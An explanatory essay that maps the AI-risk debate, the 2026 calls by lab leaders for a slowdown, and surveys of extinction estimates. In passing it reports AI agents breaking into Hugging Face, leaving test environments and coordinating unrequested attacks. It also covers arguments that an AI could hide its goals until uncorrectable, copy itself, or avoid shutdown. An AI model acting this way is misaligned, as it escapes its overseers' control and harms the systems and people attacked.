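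|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Far beyond people | Yes, through markets and rival AIs | Yes, but it would be a mistake |
| Company leaders who build and warn | Far beyond people, perhaps soon | Yes, with enough care and time | They can slow it but not stop it |
| Advocates of a halt | Far beyond people | Not with any known method | Yes, by international agreement |
| People who expect slow adoption | Much more capable, but unevenly | Yes, mainly through stronger institutions | Slow adoption already limits its effects |
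| Critics who stress present harms | Less than companies claim | Only if people control the companies | Yes, people can refuse to build or use it |

Accelerationists and advocates of a halt are the fiercest opponents in this debate, but their main factual disagreement is over whether advanced AI can be controlled. Both expect AI to become enormously capable, and both think governments could hold it back, which is why accelerationists fight regulation so hard.

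### Accelerationists and the cost of delay

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the best-known accelerationist text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in 2023. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) notes that he believes more technology can solve any material problem and that markets will spread the gains. His best argument is that if AI could save lives, slowing it down leaves some people to die. The manifesto calls such deaths a form of murder. Lost benefits should count against a delay, but the manifesto leaves out the harms that a delay might prevent.

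A more recent argument is about power. In November 2026 Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked a proposal for a legal speed limit on AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that the proposal dealt at length with controlling AI but ignored the need to control the officials who could switch it off. He also thought only the largest companies could afford to comply, so they would write the rules and shut out competitors. These are good reasons to design a regulator carefully, but they have no bearing on how dangerous the technology is.

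Opponents accuse accelerationists of blind optimism. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who also thinks the dangers are overstated, defends that view in more detail than the manifesto does. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks down the argument he made on Lex Fridman's podcast. He expects AI to improve gradually and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. He also expects people's own AI assistants to block hostile AIs, much as spam filters block junk mail, and argues that countermeasures have followed every earlier breakthrough. His argument is reasonable as long as people survive each failure and can try again.

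### Builders who warn

The leaders of several AI companies say that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they keep building it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends this decision to keep building most fully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster.

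On this view, a careful company can also make its rivals safer. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

Critics see hubris in this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that Amodei asserts without much argument that good choices can make the risk very small. Amodei answers that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is reassuring only if the company would notice the danger in time, and its income gives it a reason to overlook it.

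### Advocates of a halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue for an international ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing its goals line by line, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what goals it has. A system might behave well while people can still correct it, then pursue something else once they cannot. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone.

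According to Soares, some experts put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2–20% and others put it above 90%. He argues that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed in this way about its safety.

Critics accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of hubris for being almost certain how a machine that nobody has built would behave. The two reply that they can reliably predict an outcome without knowing the details, just as a beginner can predict that she will lose to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will make. The comparison holds only if an AI would be working against people, which their critics doubt.

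A second charge is that research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) assumes determinism. Oldenburg and Papyshev direct this charge at MIRI's essay *The Problem*, which they call fatalistic because it treats extinction as virtually certain unless governments act. But a doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist. MIRI likewise thinks that governments can stop the technology, which a determinist would deny.

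The charge fits some older writers better. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described the Singularity, his name for the merging of human and machine intelligence, as humanity's destiny. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suspect that such thinking also reached more careful researchers. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom took his dates for human-level AI from surveys of experts. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised, so many probably already took the idea seriously. This is a fair reason to doubt Bostrom's dates, but it does not affect his argument about what such an AI might do.

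### Slow adoption and present harms

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a middle position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which would explain why mathematics has changed faster than management.

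People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly may find this complacent. The AI agents that broke into the software site Hugging Face in 2026 did not need any organisation to adopt them first. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence. Better-protected computers would limit the damage from an attack by either a criminal or a runaway program.

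The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru think that talk of superintelligence distracts people from what companies are already doing. When an open letter proposed a pause in 2023, they and two co-authors answered that harm comes from the people and firms who deploy these systems. They listed worker exploitation, mass data copying and the concentration of power. The technology writer Paris Marx has made similar complaints about AI hype. Their case has the advantage that people can test it without a forecast, by investigating harms that already exist.

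Bender is also known for calling language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together without understanding them. Opponents accuse critics like her of refusing to see what AI can do, and events have strengthened that accusation. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto cites the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign of how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its own systems.

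The critics' best reply is that a company that treats workers or data badly can do more harm with a better model, an argument that holds even if AI is powerful. Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), also defends people's right to refuse to build or use a harmful system, which brings it closer to the advocates of a halt than either side usually admits.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

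The argument about whether anyone could slow AI changed considerably during 2026. On 26 January Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described the dangers of powerful AI and began a plan for dealing with them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him calling the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". He also wrote that even substantially slowing the technology was untenable, because the recipe was simple and authoritarian countries would continue if democracies held back. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development.

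On 28 July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that development could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world had no tools for setting a common pace. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

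OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a post on the blog thezvi, gives rough estimates of the share of staff who signed, using LinkedIn for the size of each workforce. The shares were about 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI, and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. The signatories included several chief scientists, so the worry was not confined to junior staff. But the estimates do not show what the large majority who did not sign believed.

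On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him as saying both companies were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, estimated the danger at above 10% that month.

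Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

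Amodei also explained why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a serious cyberattack, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Because models now misbehaved in ways researchers could learn from, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company first, then coordinating companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

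Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed publicly within hours. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay a step along the "right path forward". Musk soon qualified his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

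Governments were less willing. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September six technology executives signed a White House accord on safety. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it includes internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit the pace of development. The White House also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help with the last of Amodei's steps.

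Companies kept releasing models through the autumn. Google released four between mid-October and 18 November, and Anthropic released new ones on 22 September and 9 November.

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay on pacing. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research was exempt. He asked Congress to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier developers. He still described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

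### What the episode says about inevitability

In January Amodei thought that slowing AI substantially was untenable, but by September he was proposing to slow it, with his main rivals' approval. His earlier judgement depended partly on what other people would accept, which can change within months. Anyone who treated that judgement as a law of technology would have ruled out a slowdown just before the industry's leaders began to discuss one.

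But a company may support a general slowdown even if it plans to carry on, because it would benefit if the others held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this problem in July. By December, companies had reported only short delays in training, of at least six weeks at Anthropic and two weeks at OpenAI. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, but that was before he called for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported METR's finding that, with help from AI, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast. Frontier AI may well have been advancing faster in December than in January.

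The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that even the promised waiting period is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car. For the sake of argument, he supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. If each waiting period delayed the next generation by its full length, the total would be

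6 × 14 = 84 days under Anthropic's rule

6 × 60 to 6 × 90 = 360 to 540 days under the proposed law

The law could therefore provide roughly the year or more that Amodei hoped for in September, compared with less than three months under Anthropic's own rule. Both totals are upper limits, because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits.

The episode also does not settle whether powerful AI will arrive at all. A delay does not mean that it will never arrive, and hardly anyone with the power to stop development had tried to.

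### Are the warnings marketing?

Some people see warnings that AI might end the world as a sales pitch, because they make the product sound powerful and its makers important. In 2023 Andreessen suggested that some of the executives who warned about AI were opportunists who stood to gain from rules that kept out start-ups. Critics who focus on AI's present harms disagree with him about most things, but they often agree that warnings of extinction feed the hype.

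The blog Tech Trenches argues against Anthropic's November announcement in *Same Song, New Ticker*. It argues that nobody outside the company could check when training had been due to start, and that Anthropic alone would decide when it was ready. It adds that the products that brought in money had arrived on time, and that the announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq.

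The same blog gives some evidence in the company's favour. Anthropic had told investors about the delay in its 26 October prospectus, which listed safety measures among the risks to its business. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so the blogger accepts that the company did delay something. Marketing may explain when and how Anthropic publicised the delay, but not why it happened.

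A claim can be true even if the person making it has a motive, although outsiders can learn little from a company's worry when the company profits from sounding worried. Coxon gave up his job, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, and MIRI has no AI product to sell. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed. Marketing therefore cannot fully explain why people hold this belief, although sincere people can be wrong.

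### How likely people think extinction is

Estimates of the risk differ enormously, partly because people are estimating different things.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | AI causing human extinction by 2100 |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | The same |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% | Extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power |
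| Elon Musk | 10–20% | AI killing all humans |

The first three figures are medians, and Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* reports Musk's. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. It recruited 11 experts in relevant fields who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, discussed it with each other and revised their forecasts. This design is called an adversarial collaboration because opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

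| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group still saw about 170 times as much risk as the sceptics did. Participants changed their views only slightly, and many did not attribute even those changes to the discussions.

A gap of this size can decide whether a slowdown is worthwhile. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cost 10 million lives, because cures would come a year later, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the delay is justified if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

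10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points

If the delay caused 10 million deaths, someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept it even if it removed only 1% of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% should refuse, because even removing all of it would not quite make up for those deaths. The 10 million figure is invented, and the sceptic's answer depends on it. If the delay caused only a million deaths, she should accept it if it removed a little over a tenth of the risk.

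### What the two groups disagreed about

In the collaboration, both the sceptics and the concerned group gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, compared with 40% from the concerned group. The disagreement therefore can't be explained by sceptics doubting that AI would become powerful or being confident that everything would turn out well.

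The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about how quickly and how completely things could go wrong. Some sceptics thought an AI would also need great physical abilities to kill everyone, and that people would stay involved in important decisions. They treated extinction as an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. The concerned group thought creating something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. Each side put the burden of proof on the other, much as opposing regulators do.

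The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was an evaluator such as METR discovering that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. In the 2026 incidents, agents left their test environments and broke into other systems, which is relevant but covers only part of the question.

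In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with what had happened. The forecasts of people who saw a high long-term risk had been neither clearly better nor clearly worse than those of people who saw a low one, so short-term accuracy does not show which group to believe about extinction.

Whether either group is biased depends on how it responds to new evidence, not on how far apart the two remain. Amodei partly passes this test because he cited faster progress and a specific incident when he changed his mind about pace. The eight weeks of discussion in 2023 were a weaker test because the participants mostly exchanged arguments they could already have read.

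### Causes, forecasts and history

Koçak and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement in a much larger set of statements, everything that guests said about AI's risks on Lex Fridman's podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break these statements down into conclusions and premises, and found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They then paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, identified the premises that could not both be true, and picked out the "roots", the conflicts that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

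| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without a bug for a century or more.

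These results suggest that the dispute is mostly about how the world works, and that research could settle some of it. They do not show that evidence, rather than attitude, led people to their beliefs, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about that. The study lists LeCun's premise that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs as a fact, but it is also a fair statement of techno-optimism. The study is also limited because one interviewer chose all the guests, and because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, so the software had to infer them. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

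Fisher and Severini think that such disagreements rest largely on assumptions about history. They ask why some people expect AI to transform society while others do not, and find three underlying questions:

- whether a machine can be intelligent, and how anyone would know;
- how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology;
- whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall.

Both sides have made wrong predictions by extending a curve. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would become practically vertical by 2025. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, a leading critic of such predictions, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92%.

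Fisher and Severini suggest that questions about the nature of intelligence and the speed of innovation may never have complete answers. That seems right for intelligence, but the speed of innovation can be measured. They cite a 2020 study by economists who found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so each discovery took more and more effort. If AI doubled research productivity, it would cancel about 13 years of that decline. METR's finding about Anthropic's models suggests that something close to one doubling has already happened in one company's AI research. It is still uncertain whether more doublings will follow and whether other fields will see them, but evidence can narrow the disagreement.

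They also warn that if enough powerful competitors believe human-level AI is inevitable, their race to build it first may make it so.

### How stories about AI narrow policy

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each camp describes the future in a way that makes its own remedy seem the only sensible one. For MIRI that remedy is an international off switch, for Andreessen it is free markets, and for DAIR it is a redistribution of power. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in government policy, such as the 2023 US executive order, which applied special rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as though more computing always meant more danger. They propose watching what systems do in use and adjusting the rules accordingly.

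They studied only one text from each camp and acknowledge that they have not shown how such stories reach policymakers. The 2023 order may have used a computing threshold simply because computing is easy to measure before a model exists. Their remedy also suits harms that people can observe and correct, but it offers less protection against a first failure that nobody survives, which is what worries MIRI.

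People widened the options in the July statement without first agreeing about the risk. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion. Another, his colleague Dean Ball, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but both could support preparing for one.
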